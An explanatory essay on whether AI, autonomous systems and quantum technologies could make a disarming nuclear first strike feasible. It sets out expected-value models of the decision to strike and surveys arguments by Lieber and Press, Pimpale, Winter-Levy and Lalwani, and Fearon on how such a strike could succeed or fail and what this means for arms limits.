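# Whether AI, autonomous systems or quantum computing would change nuclear first-strike calculations and willingness to limit arms

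## What a first strike must achieve, and how the decision can be calculated

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. None of the nine has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons. The standard explanation is that no attacker could count on destroying all of its rival's weapons, and that the remaining weapons would be enough to wreck the attacker's own country. Artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous machines and quantum technologies have raised doubts about whether that will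 stay true. They have also raised the question of whether governments will accept limits on their weapons before they know what the new technologies can do.

A first strike is a nuclear attack launched before the other side has used nuclear weapons. In this debate, the term means an attack that aims to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. Strategists call targeting nuclear forces and their command, rather than cities, "counterforce". A disarming strike is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A state that can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force has a second-strike capability. This capability depends less on how many weapons the state owns than on survivability, the likelihood that a weapon or command post remains usable after an attack.

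### What the attacker has to destroy

The United States keeps its long-range nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, an arrangement known as the triad. On land, 400 Minuteman III missiles stand in silos, which are reinforced underground tubes. The silos' locations are known, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Russia and China have silos too, but they also use mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. These are easy to destroy but hard to find. The United States has no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributed this to politics on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, saying that Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

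The 14 American and 13 Russian nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles rely on concealment, and Britain's nuclear force consists only of such submarines. Kristensen and Korda count 65 nuclear-capable American bombers and about 60 Russian ones, which are easy targets on the ground but can leave their bases early in a crisis. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a study for a Dutch strategic research centre, lists five ways to protect a second strike. Four are physical: having too many weapons to destroy at once, hiding them, moving them and hardening them. The fifth is to loosen the rules for launching, for instance by letting field commanders order a launch.

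If the rules are loosened, the calculation also includes the nuclear command network, which is the sensors, command posts and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the American network consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. A state whose network works fast enough can launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed, so the attacker's missiles hit empty silos.

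A president under attack would have very little time to decide how to respond. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, estimates two to three minutes at best. The president does not have to decide that quickly, since submarines and airborne bombers make a delayed response possible. Still, Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China seems to be moving towards high alert too. Kristensen and Korda report a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range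 missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, described three ways to defeat retaliation. An attacker can destroy the whole arsenal, disable the command network so that no order gets through, or intercept whatever the victim fires. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, breaks the task into six requirements which the attacker must meet simultaneously:

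- suppress launch on warning
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy all the silos
- stop the missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all

Any one of Lalwani's routes would be enough if it worked perfectly, whereas Pimpale's requirements must all be met. In practice an attacker would combine partial successes. Pimpale allows for this with missile defence, since a better defence means the strike can be less thorough.

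### Strategic stability

Theorists call a situation strategically stable when no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, divides strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that, even in a crisis, the expectation of devastating retaliation keeps states from deliberately escalating to nuclear use, and false information or a breakdown of command does not lead them to do so by mistake. Arms-race stability means that states have reason to avoid a cycle of building and counter-building, which is expensive and can produce weapons that make a first strike more attractive.

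Chyba's example is a missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. In a vulnerable silo, such a missile gives a rival an incentive to strike first, because the rival could destroy ten warheads by using two. Putting the same missile in a submarine that nobody can find removes that incentive, although Chyba notes that the rival may now fear an overwhelming first strike from the sea. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, a RAND study by Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), similarly found that, for whole arsenals, the types of weapon and the way states deploy them matter more than the totals, and that cuts in numbers alone could make a first strike more tempting.

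### Counting the survivors

Suppose a state has 200 weapons, and an attacker can destroy each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the attacker has an 87 per cent chance of leaving at least one weapon for retaliation. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

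The result depends heavily on what is counted as one weapon. An American missile submarine carries an average of 90 warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so an attacker that misses one submarine leaves about 90 warheads intact. If ten such submarines are armed and ready, and the attacker can destroy each with probability 0.9, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. At 0.99, the chance is still about 10 per cent. Missile defence would also improve the attacker's odds. If the attacker facing 200 weapons in the first example could shoot down half of those fired back, its chance of suffering no retaliation would rise from 13 to about 37 per cent.

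The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the attacker's success depends entirely on one new sensor, which has a 99 per cent chance of working and, if it works, reveals everything. The average number of survivors is still two, but there is now a 99 per cent chance that none survives and a 1 per cent chance that all 200 do. This is much better for an attacker than the same success rate spread over unrelated attempts, which is one reason strategists worry about a single breakthrough in detection. It is also why states keep several kinds of force, because a sensor that exposes submarines may not find missile-carrying trucks.

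### The gain that would justify a strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper mostly about the race to build human-level AI, gives a compact formula for the decision. Let p be the chance that the whole strike succeeds, V the gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking, which the attacker pays either way. The expected value of striking is then

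pV − (1 − p)D − I

Tan sets the value of waiting at zero, since a state that waits survives and keeps what it has. Striking is worthwhile only if the expression is greater than zero, so the smallest gain that would justify it is

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

The units are arbitrary. With D = 1,000 and I = 1, the gain has to be about 1,002 when p is 0.5, which is about as large as the disaster the attacker risks. The required gain falls to 112 when p is 0.9 and to 11 when p is 0.99.

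The threat of retaliation also deters less as p rises. Each extra unit of damage D raises the threshold by (1 − p)/p, which is a full unit at p = 0.5 but only about a hundredth of a unit at p = 0.99. A state facing a p that high gains little by making its retaliation more destructive, so it has to make retaliation more likely.

The probability p refers to success against all the weapons together, so it can be far lower than the success rate against a single weapon. An attacker with a 99 per cent success rate against each of 200 weapons, with independent outcomes, has a p of 0.13 and needs a gain of nearly 6,500.

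### When waiting is dangerous too

Waiting is safe only if the rival will not strike. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, built his analysis around this point. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) he compared three outcomes for each side (striking first, striking second and no all-out war) and added each side's estimate of the chance that the other would attack. Put into the same letters as before, with q for the chance that the rival strikes if one waits and L for the loss if it does, waiting is worth −qL instead of zero. The threshold becomes

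V = (I + (1 − p)D − qL) / p

With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and L = 1000, the necessary gain drops from 112 to about 1. A government in this position would need to gain almost nothing from war, because it would be striking to avoid the attack it expects.

Ellsberg used the term "critical risk" for the value of q at which a state is indifferent between striking and waiting. The table gives the critical risk for a state with nothing to gain from attacking except its own safety (V = 0), alongside the thresholds.

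| Chance p that the whole strike succeeds | Success rate this requires against each of 200 weapons | Gain needed if waiting is safe | Gain needed if q = 0.1 | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.134 | 99% | 6,470 | 5,720 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 99.65% | 1,002 | 802 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99.95% | 112 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99.995% | 11 | none | 1% |

*D = L = 1000 and I = 1 throughout.*

When L equals D and the cost of attacking is negligible, striking beats waiting once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds the chance that one's own strike fails. The last column applies this rule. L may well be larger than D, because a rival that strikes first uses an intact force, while a victim retaliates with whatever is left. A larger L lowers the critical risk further.

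Ellsberg drew practical advice from this. The United States was then considering fixed, unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have added a good deal to an American first strike. Moscow would have had more to fear from waiting, and would have needed less evidence of an American attack before striking first looked sensible. Submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles had the opposite effect, because they made retaliation more certain without greatly improving a first strike. On this reasoning, a state can make itself less safe by acquiring a weapon that threatens its rival's forces, even if it never means to use it. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether such mutual fear has influenced leaders in real crises.

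### What the formula leaves out

The calculation leaves out moral restraint, unless I is taken to include it. Pimpale notes that American and Soviet leaders had serious humanitarian reservations, and that fallout from even a perfect counterforce strike was expected during the Cold War to kill tens of millions in the target country. Fallout can also drift into neutral and allied countries. An attacker that disarmed Russia completely would also have shown the world that it was willing to start a nuclear war, and it would still face other nuclear powers, including China with roughly 620 warheads.

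Tan also simplifies by giving waiting a value of zero. Ellsberg pointed out that peace can get worse for a government, through losses in a limited war, the defection of allies or an uprising at home, and that each of these reduces the advantage of waiting over striking. He also listed reasons why an attack might come even when the calculation favours waiting, including misjudged payoffs, impulsive leaders and subordinates who act without orders. He thought his framework was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

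The formula takes a single p as given, so its most important omission is probably doubt about p itself. No state has ever tried a disarming strike, and no exercise can test one at full scale. Ellison and colleagues recall that the strategist Alain Enthoven told a general he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Suppose advisers tell a leader that p is 0.99, and the leader thinks there is one chance in ten that they are wrong and the true figure is 0.5. The average estimate is then 0.941, and the necessary gain rises from 11 to about 64. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that was said to know with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were.

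### The technologies, and two separate questions

AI means computer systems that do tasks that once needed human judgement, such as picking a faint signal out of noisy data, finding flaws in software or designing equipment. An autonomous system is a machine that searches, tracks or attacks without step-by-step human control. Quantum computing uses quantum states to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can, including the problems that much public-key encryption relies on. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages over open networks. Quantum sensing is a different technology that uses quantum effects to measure magnetic fields, gravity or motion. Chyba calls AI an enabling technology, meaning that it affects many weapons and kinds of intelligence work without being a weapon itself, and he puts quantum computing in the same group.

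The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* describes a form of attack that worries many strategists. It would combine AI-assisted global surveillance, swarms of stealthy autonomous craft and very fast munitions against submarines and mobile missiles, with cyberattacks on the command network. The table shows which part of a nuclear force each technology might affect. These are proposed possibilities, and several may fail for physical or practical reasons.

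| Technology | Part of the force at risk | Proposed effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Submarines and mobile launchers | Combines data from many sensors to find and follow them |
| AI | Command network | Finds software flaws that an attacker could use to confuse or delay a response |
| AI | Surviving missiles in flight | Makes interceptors cheaper to design and build |
| Autonomous systems | Submarines and mobile launchers | Search for them, follow them and perhaps attack |
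| Quantum computing | Command network | Breaks some of the encryption that protects messages |
| Quantum sensing | Submarines | Detects small magnetic disturbances from a hull |

The table omits silos because they have never been hard to find. Accurate missiles already threaten them, but the new technologies could affect whether the defender launches its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them.

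Each of these tools can also help the defender. The *Introduction* mentions better protection of command networks and better sorting of real warnings from noise, either of which would lower p or q. The direction of the overall effect is therefore not obvious. Kristensen and Korda say AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, presumably in supporting work such as maintenance and training rather than in launch decisions.

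Whether these technologies change the decision to strike depends on how they affect p and q, and what leaders believe p and q to be. A separate question is whether states postpone restraint until the technologies mature. Restraint here means limits on weapons or their use, whether by treaty, political pledge or unilateral decision. A technology is mature when its military effect is known well enough to plan and bargain on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, but the cause can't be inferred from the expiry alone.

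A government's confidence in its nuclear forces does not determine whether it will accept limits on arms. It may be sure that its submarines are safe and still refuse a treaty because it hopes for an advantage later. Pimpale expects something like this of any state with a large lead in AI, since it would see no reason to sign an agreement that benefits only the state that is behind. Another government may think its forces are becoming vulnerable and want limits sooner for that reason.

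## The view that AI could make a disarming strike possible

Nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy well before modern AI, according to *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argued that accurate missiles make hardened sites less secure, remote sensing makes weapons harder to hide, and arms cuts since the Cold War have left an attacker with fewer targets. Pimpale builds on their work to argue that AI could make a disarming strike possible.

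### Accuracy and sensors before modern AI

The chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief in which Lieber and Press summarise their article. Land-based missiles improved less because they started from a higher level. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press told a Japanese defence symposium that two Minuteman III warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and about a 96 per cent chance by December 2023, when he spoke.

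Lieber and Press concluded that a plausible strike could destroy even 200 silos. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target and the outcomes are independent, firing one warhead at each silo leaves an average of 20 intact. Firing two at each leaves an average of two, with a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. A third warhead per silo raises that chance to 82 per cent. Attackers used to be limited to two per silo because the first explosions could destroy the warheads arriving behind them. Press thinks improved accuracy has largely removed this problem, making complete disarming strikes on large forces possible for the first time since the 1950s. The attacker would still need 600 warheads, and the missiles would have to be in their silos when the warheads arrived.

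Accuracy also allows smaller explosions. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. The typical miss distance of the best American missiles was 183 metres in the mid-1980s, and new fuzes have cut the effective distance to about 60. Press rounds this improvement to two halvings, which would allow a warhead one sixty-fourth as powerful. His own distances imply about one twenty-eighth, which would still let a 12-kiloton warhead replace one of 335 kilotons. Very accurate warheads can also destroy a silo by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout, whereas older warheads had to explode on the ground.

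Citing the 2017 article, Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a missile that typically lands within 50 metres of a silo needs only 5 kilotons to destroy it, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs 0.3 kilotons. By 2017 some shorter-range missiles were accurate to 50 metres, but no intercontinental ones were. Pimpale expects an attack with 0.3-kiloton warheads to cause tens of thousands of deaths. For comparison, he cites a 1986 simulation of half-megaton ground explosions on the American silos, which estimated between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from fallout. His own estimate seems to count only attacks on silos. In the same simulation, attacks on bomber bases, which are closer to cities, killed at least another four million people through blast alone, so the attacker would need small warheads there too to keep deaths low. Lieber and Press (2016) had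 already asked how deterrence would work once using nuclear weapons no longer meant mass slaughter.

The argument about concealment rested on trends, with fewer calculations to support it. The American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have all improved since then. Very little of this depended on AI as it now exists, and the gains in accuracy came from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and fuzes. In 2023 Press described AI as playing a supporting role, sorting sensor data to pick out hidden or moving targets. He thought that no single trend was likely to be transformative and that a careful state could still build a force that would survive.

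The silo figures are for American attacks on other countries. *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, modelled a Russian attack on American silos and assumed that Russia's missiles never failed. The largest attack still left about 102 American missiles, and the smallest left about 205. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines. Even the United States would need many warheads for a disarming strike. Lieber and Press published a model of an American surprise attack on Russia in 2006 that used 2,890 warheads, more than all nuclear states together now keep on high alert. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed.

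The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability” by Lieber and Press*, noted that Russia had since sent more of its missile submarines to sea and deployed more mobile missiles. Another physicist, Alvin Saperstein, objected that Lieber and Press had not established a significant threat to submarines. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT objected that they had listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with improvements in hiding them. Lieber and Press replied in 2018 that the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, and that hardened sites matter even to mobile forces, which shelter in them and take orders from them. Their reply answers the question of hardening well but doesn't supply the comparison that Carr and MacDonald wanted.

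Lieber and Press also oppose further nuclear cuts. Cold War treaties removed targets along with the weapons that could hit them, since only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened sites. Conventional missiles and anti-submarine forces now threaten nuclear weapons too, and a treaty that cuts only warheads leaves those forces free to grow. This objection largely wouldn't apply to a treaty that also covered conventional forces, and it isn't a reason for states to wait until a technology matures before agreeing to limits.

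### Pimpale's argument from cost

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. In his account, AI matters mainly because it would make the necessary equipment affordable. The table covers his six requirements.

| Requirement | What the attacker would use | What AI would add, in Pimpale's view |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Missiles fired from submarines on low, fast paths; cyberattacks | Little for the missiles, much for the cyberattacks |
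| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites; underwater drones | Cheaper satellites; drones that can work alone |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | Little, since a state could build the network today |
| Destroy silos | Fast, accurate missiles | Better guidance |
| Stop surviving missiles | Large numbers of interceptors on the ground and in orbit | A large cut in the cost of each interceptor |
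| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Very small warheads | Guidance good enough to make them work |

Pimpale's economic argument rests on aerospace being largely office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Component prices also include design costs. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military products also require security clearances and more paperwork. Pimpale expects AI to do most of this office work by the mid-2030s and to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the country that leads in AI.

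If AI made missile interceptors cheaper, it would change the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. Suppose a rival can build a nuclear missile for $1 million and the country leading in AI needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The leader must then spend ten dollars for each dollar the rival spends, and would lose an arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stays the same, the leader spends only ten cents for each dollar the rival spends.

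However, Pimpale's example assumes a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would only bring the two sides level. The example also assumes that every interceptor hits. By his account, the ground-based interceptors that now defend the United States each have about a 55 per cent chance of hitting, so four are needed for a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead.

| Cost of one interceptor | Cost of the rival's missile | Leader's spending per rival dollar, one interceptor per missile | Four interceptors per missile |
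|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $10 | $40 |
| $3.3 million (threefold cut) | $1 million | $3.30 | $13 |
| $1 million (tenfold cut) | $1 million | $1 | $4 |
| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | $1 million | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 (rival's costs fall tenfold too) | $1 | $4 |

*One warhead per missile throughout.*

The leader doesn't have to win this race against an intact arsenal, because its interceptors only have to stop the weapons that survive its first strike. The ratio matters most if the rival responds by building more. Pimpale expects such a build-up to work for a while, until the leader catches up because of its lower costs.

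### Whether cheaper design means cheaper weapons

The accounts of the two rocket companies don't support a tenfold cut by themselves. If research, development, administration and sales cost nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of spending would remain, so costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues for this on the grounds that production costs include engineers' work and the price of over-designed components, but they also include welding, assembly and raw materials.

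The cost of silos might limit how much AI could save on missile interceptors. Pimpale puts the price of a current American ground-based interceptor at $70 million and thinks AI could help bring it down to $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could build it for a quarter of the present price without AI, so AI would account for roughly a sixfold cut. Each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and he doesn't expect AI to make silos much cheaper. The combined cost of an interceptor and its silo would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than fourfold. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to spread the cost of silos.

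Pimpale's $20 billion estimate for 100,000 interceptors in orbit assumes that reusable rockets will cut launch costs from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At today's price, launching them would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion. He calls mass production the central technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge of how to make things reliably in large numbers is held by the people who do the work, and AI may not be able to learn it from documents.

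### A sudden lead

High costs would matter less if the leading country advanced too fast for others to respond. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the survival of deterrence partly to the slow pace of military technology. Long-range missiles arrived gradually enough for both superpowers to put weapons in submarines and silos. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces, and Moscow would have been tempted to act first. An AI that automated military research might put one country years or decades ahead of its rivals and create a similar situation.

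Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into the ability to disarm a rival. The rival would develop countermeasures in that time, but he expects the leader to overcome them faster than the rival can produce new ones. AI that helps develop better AI could widen the lead.

The essay considers it unlikely that a strike could destroy a major power's weapons outright, since decoys are cheap and an attacker would have to hit everything at the same moment. It finds a strike combined with missile defence more plausible. Its answer to whether an American lead could undermine China's deterrent is "Probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could keep rebuilding its second-strike capability. Russia has almost no AI industry, and the essay expects it to lose influence gradually through economic decline, perhaps without any attack.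 Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed to a disarming strike.

### Whether rivals would have the same tools

The size of a country's lead in AI matters more than how good the best AI is. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equivalent AI long before the United States had finished two to five years of construction, and could use it to design decoys, quieter submarines or cheaper missiles.

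Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead in AI to defeat nuclear deterrence. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels and suggest that a large enough military advantage may require being at level 30 while a rival is at level 15. A lead of one level would achieve little. Competitors can steal a leading model, since current security can't keep out a determined state, train their own model on its answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Even a large lead in software might not turn quickly into weapons, because robotics is progressing slowly.

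These obstacles could weaken. AI may improve security, and governments that see AI as a military secret would guard it better than companies do now. A copied model is also of limited use to a state that lacks the computers to run it widely or the industry to build what it designs. These shortages are a bigger problem for Russia, Pakistan and North Korea than for China. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best, although in late 2026 the best freely available ones were only months behind.

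### Meeting every requirement at once, and unnoticed

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of four requirements (suppressing launch on warning and destroying the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos), and the chances are independent, it has a 66 per cent chance of meeting all four. If it would lose 1,000 units from retaliation and 1 from the attack itself, it would need to gain about 526 to justify striking. Adding a missile defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping whatever is left raises the strike's chance of success to 97 per cent and lowers the necessary gain to about 37. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes a disarming strike viable. But such a defence would be hard to achieve. If one submarine with 90 warheads survives, a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all requires stopping each with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

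Keeping the preparations secret would be even harder. Pimpale thinks a strike would be most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But he says that large fields of interceptors can't be disguised and would take three to five years to build. A rival that saw them being built would probably send its launchers out on patrol and more of its submarines to sea, removing the conditions that made the strike feasible. He suggests that an attacker could pass off some satellites as something else, such as data centres in orbit. It could also abandon secrecy and use its growing advantage to extract concessions without a war. That would avoid the gamble of a surprise attack, but it would give the rival years to respond.

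### AI progress by late 2026

One part of Pimpale's forecast looks too slow. Earlier in 2026, he wrote that AI could complete tasks that take a person an hour with 80 per cent reliability, and he expected it to handle multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, more than three working days. METR's figure is for 50 per cent reliability, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it also found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If AI's engineering ability improves at a similar pace, the savings in design that Pimpale expects in the mid-2030s could arrive around 2030 or sooner.

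METR's tasks are mostly software, and Pimpale considers AI still weak at physical reasoning. He also expects research to slow once it has to wait for people to run experiments. Faster AI would let a country start building cheaply sooner, but it would shorten the three to five years of construction much less, so a seven-month lead would still run out before the interceptors were in place.

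## The view that retaliation will remain possible

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI is unlikely to let one major nuclear power disarm another. They accept that AI could help an attacker destroy weapons, disable the command network and intercept missiles, but they doubt it could bring the attacker close enough to certainty to act. They explained their reasoning at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025.

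If retaliation remains possible, nuclear weapons will limit what even a dominant AI power can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to make either government give way on its own vital interests. The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also thinks that even an AI far more capable than people would not free a country from the danger of losing its cities.

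### Succeeding everywhere at once

The parts of a nuclear force protect one another. Explosions at the silos would alert submarine crews and send mobile launchers into hiding, so an attacker has to hit everything at nearly the same moment or give the surviving forces a chance to fire. Attacking the command network gradually is just as hard, because the victim may take it for the start of a nuclear attack and launch while it still can. Even destroying the network completely might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry letters that may order it and Russia built a system, Perimeter, to trigger it automatically.

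An attacker might be able to relax this requirement. Winter-Levy accepts that a cyberattack could delay the victim's response and give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the realistic purpose of attacking the command network is to paralyze it for a few minutes or hours, so that the attacker can strike whatever it missed. But the attacker would have to know in advance that the paralysis would last long enough.

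### An operation nobody can rehearse

An attacker would have trouble finding out whether its malware would work. Testing it on a rival's live command network could look like the opening of a first strike, and staying inside the network long enough to be ready risks discovery. The attacker would have to practise on a model instead, and the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about one of the most secret systems in the world.

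Fearon contrasts a disarming strike with a national air traffic system. Both are extremely complex, but air traffic controllers run their system every day and learn from its failures, whereas a disarming strike would happen only once. AI might improve simulations of a strike, but with no real cases to check them against, it would be hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

A planner cannot run a full trial of a disarming strike, and basic statistics show how large a gap in knowledge this leaves. To be 95 per cent confident that an operation fails less than one time in ten, a planner would need 29 full trials in a row without a failure. For less than one time in a hundred, the planner would need 299.

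The attacker can test some parts of a first strike in peacetime, by flying missiles on test ranges and practising following submarines. These tests reveal much less about weapons the attacker has never detected. If an AI system locates 90 launchers and spies later confirm every one, the attacker learns that the system raises few false alarms, but not whether the rival has 90 launchers or 100.

### Cheap ways to create doubt

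The rival will also try to make the attacker's information worse. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect threatened states to respond as they did throughout the Cold War, and list many measures that need no advanced technology. A state can hang nets over roads, build decoys, and have its launchers send fewer radio signals or drive faster. On open ground, a launcher that moves twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large by the time a missile arrives. Lalwani draws on Thomas MacDonald's work for mobile launchers, and Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

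Some countermeasures work specifically against AI. A system that tells warheads from decoys has to learn from examples, and a rival can stage its missile tests to make those examples misleading. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues more broadly that AI will help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may become a "fog of war machine" because it makes deception more effective.

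Geist also argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike is a problem that no computer, however advanced, could solve. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right, because proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern its hardest cases. A particular attacker might face an easier case or need only an approximate answer. Fearon's point about missing information is harder to rebut. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. A launcher crew could pick its next hiding place the same way, so the attacker would have to see the launcher move.

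Fearon admits that this kind of argument has a limit. A state can counter hacking by disconnecting its command network from the internet, and a perfect missile defence by smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. But Fearon has no countermeasure if someone supposes that AI could brainwash a country's leaders. He thinks that once people can attribute any power to AI, useful discussion of policy becomes impossible.

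### Staking a country on a machine's assurance

A countermeasure can be useful without defeating a sensor if it makes the attacking leader less sure of success, because in Tan's formula even small doubts greatly raise the gain needed to justify a strike. The table shows how the required gain depends on the leader's estimate of the chance that the strike will fail because an AI system was wrong when it reported that it had found every weapon and that the strike was certain to work.

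| Leader's doubt about the system | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 54 |
| 10% | 112 |
| 20% | 251 |

*D = 1000 and I = 1, with waiting assumed safe.*

When the leader's doubt is small, each percentage point raises the gain needed to justify an attack by roughly a hundredth of D, the damage from retaliation. D is so much larger than I, the cost of attacking, that the first point of doubt multiplies the necessary gain by eleven. Decoys that raise doubt from 1 to 5 per cent multiply that gain by almost five again, even though the system is still probably right.

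Winter-Levy adds that leaders may hold back even when they are confident a first strike would succeed. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did and didn't attack, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. This is evidence of moral and political restraint, but it is weaker evidence of how leaders would treat a claim to have found every enemy weapon, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to find at the time.

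The argument from doubt could also weaken with time. Lalwani asks how a president would judge such a claim today. A president who had relied on AI intelligence for ten years and seldom seen it fail might be more willing to believe it. But experience could have the opposite effect. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that people may become less likely to trust AI systems too much as they learn more about them.

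### Whether a few survivors are enough

The formula treats any failure as a complete disaster, which is a disputed assumption. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described the long-running disagreement. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American government policy, see a real difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found the second view fairly persuasive and imagined an attack that destroyed 295 of 300 weapons.

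Her example shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose that 300 weapons landing on the attacker's country would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If any retaliation counts as the full disaster, the five surviving weapons would also cause a loss of 1,000, and no plausible gain would justify the strike. If damage is proportional to the number of weapons, they would cause a loss of about 17. The attack itself adds 1, so the expected loss from striking is about 18, while the expected loss from waiting is 1,000 multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks first. Striking is then the better choice if a leader puts that chance above about 2 per cent.

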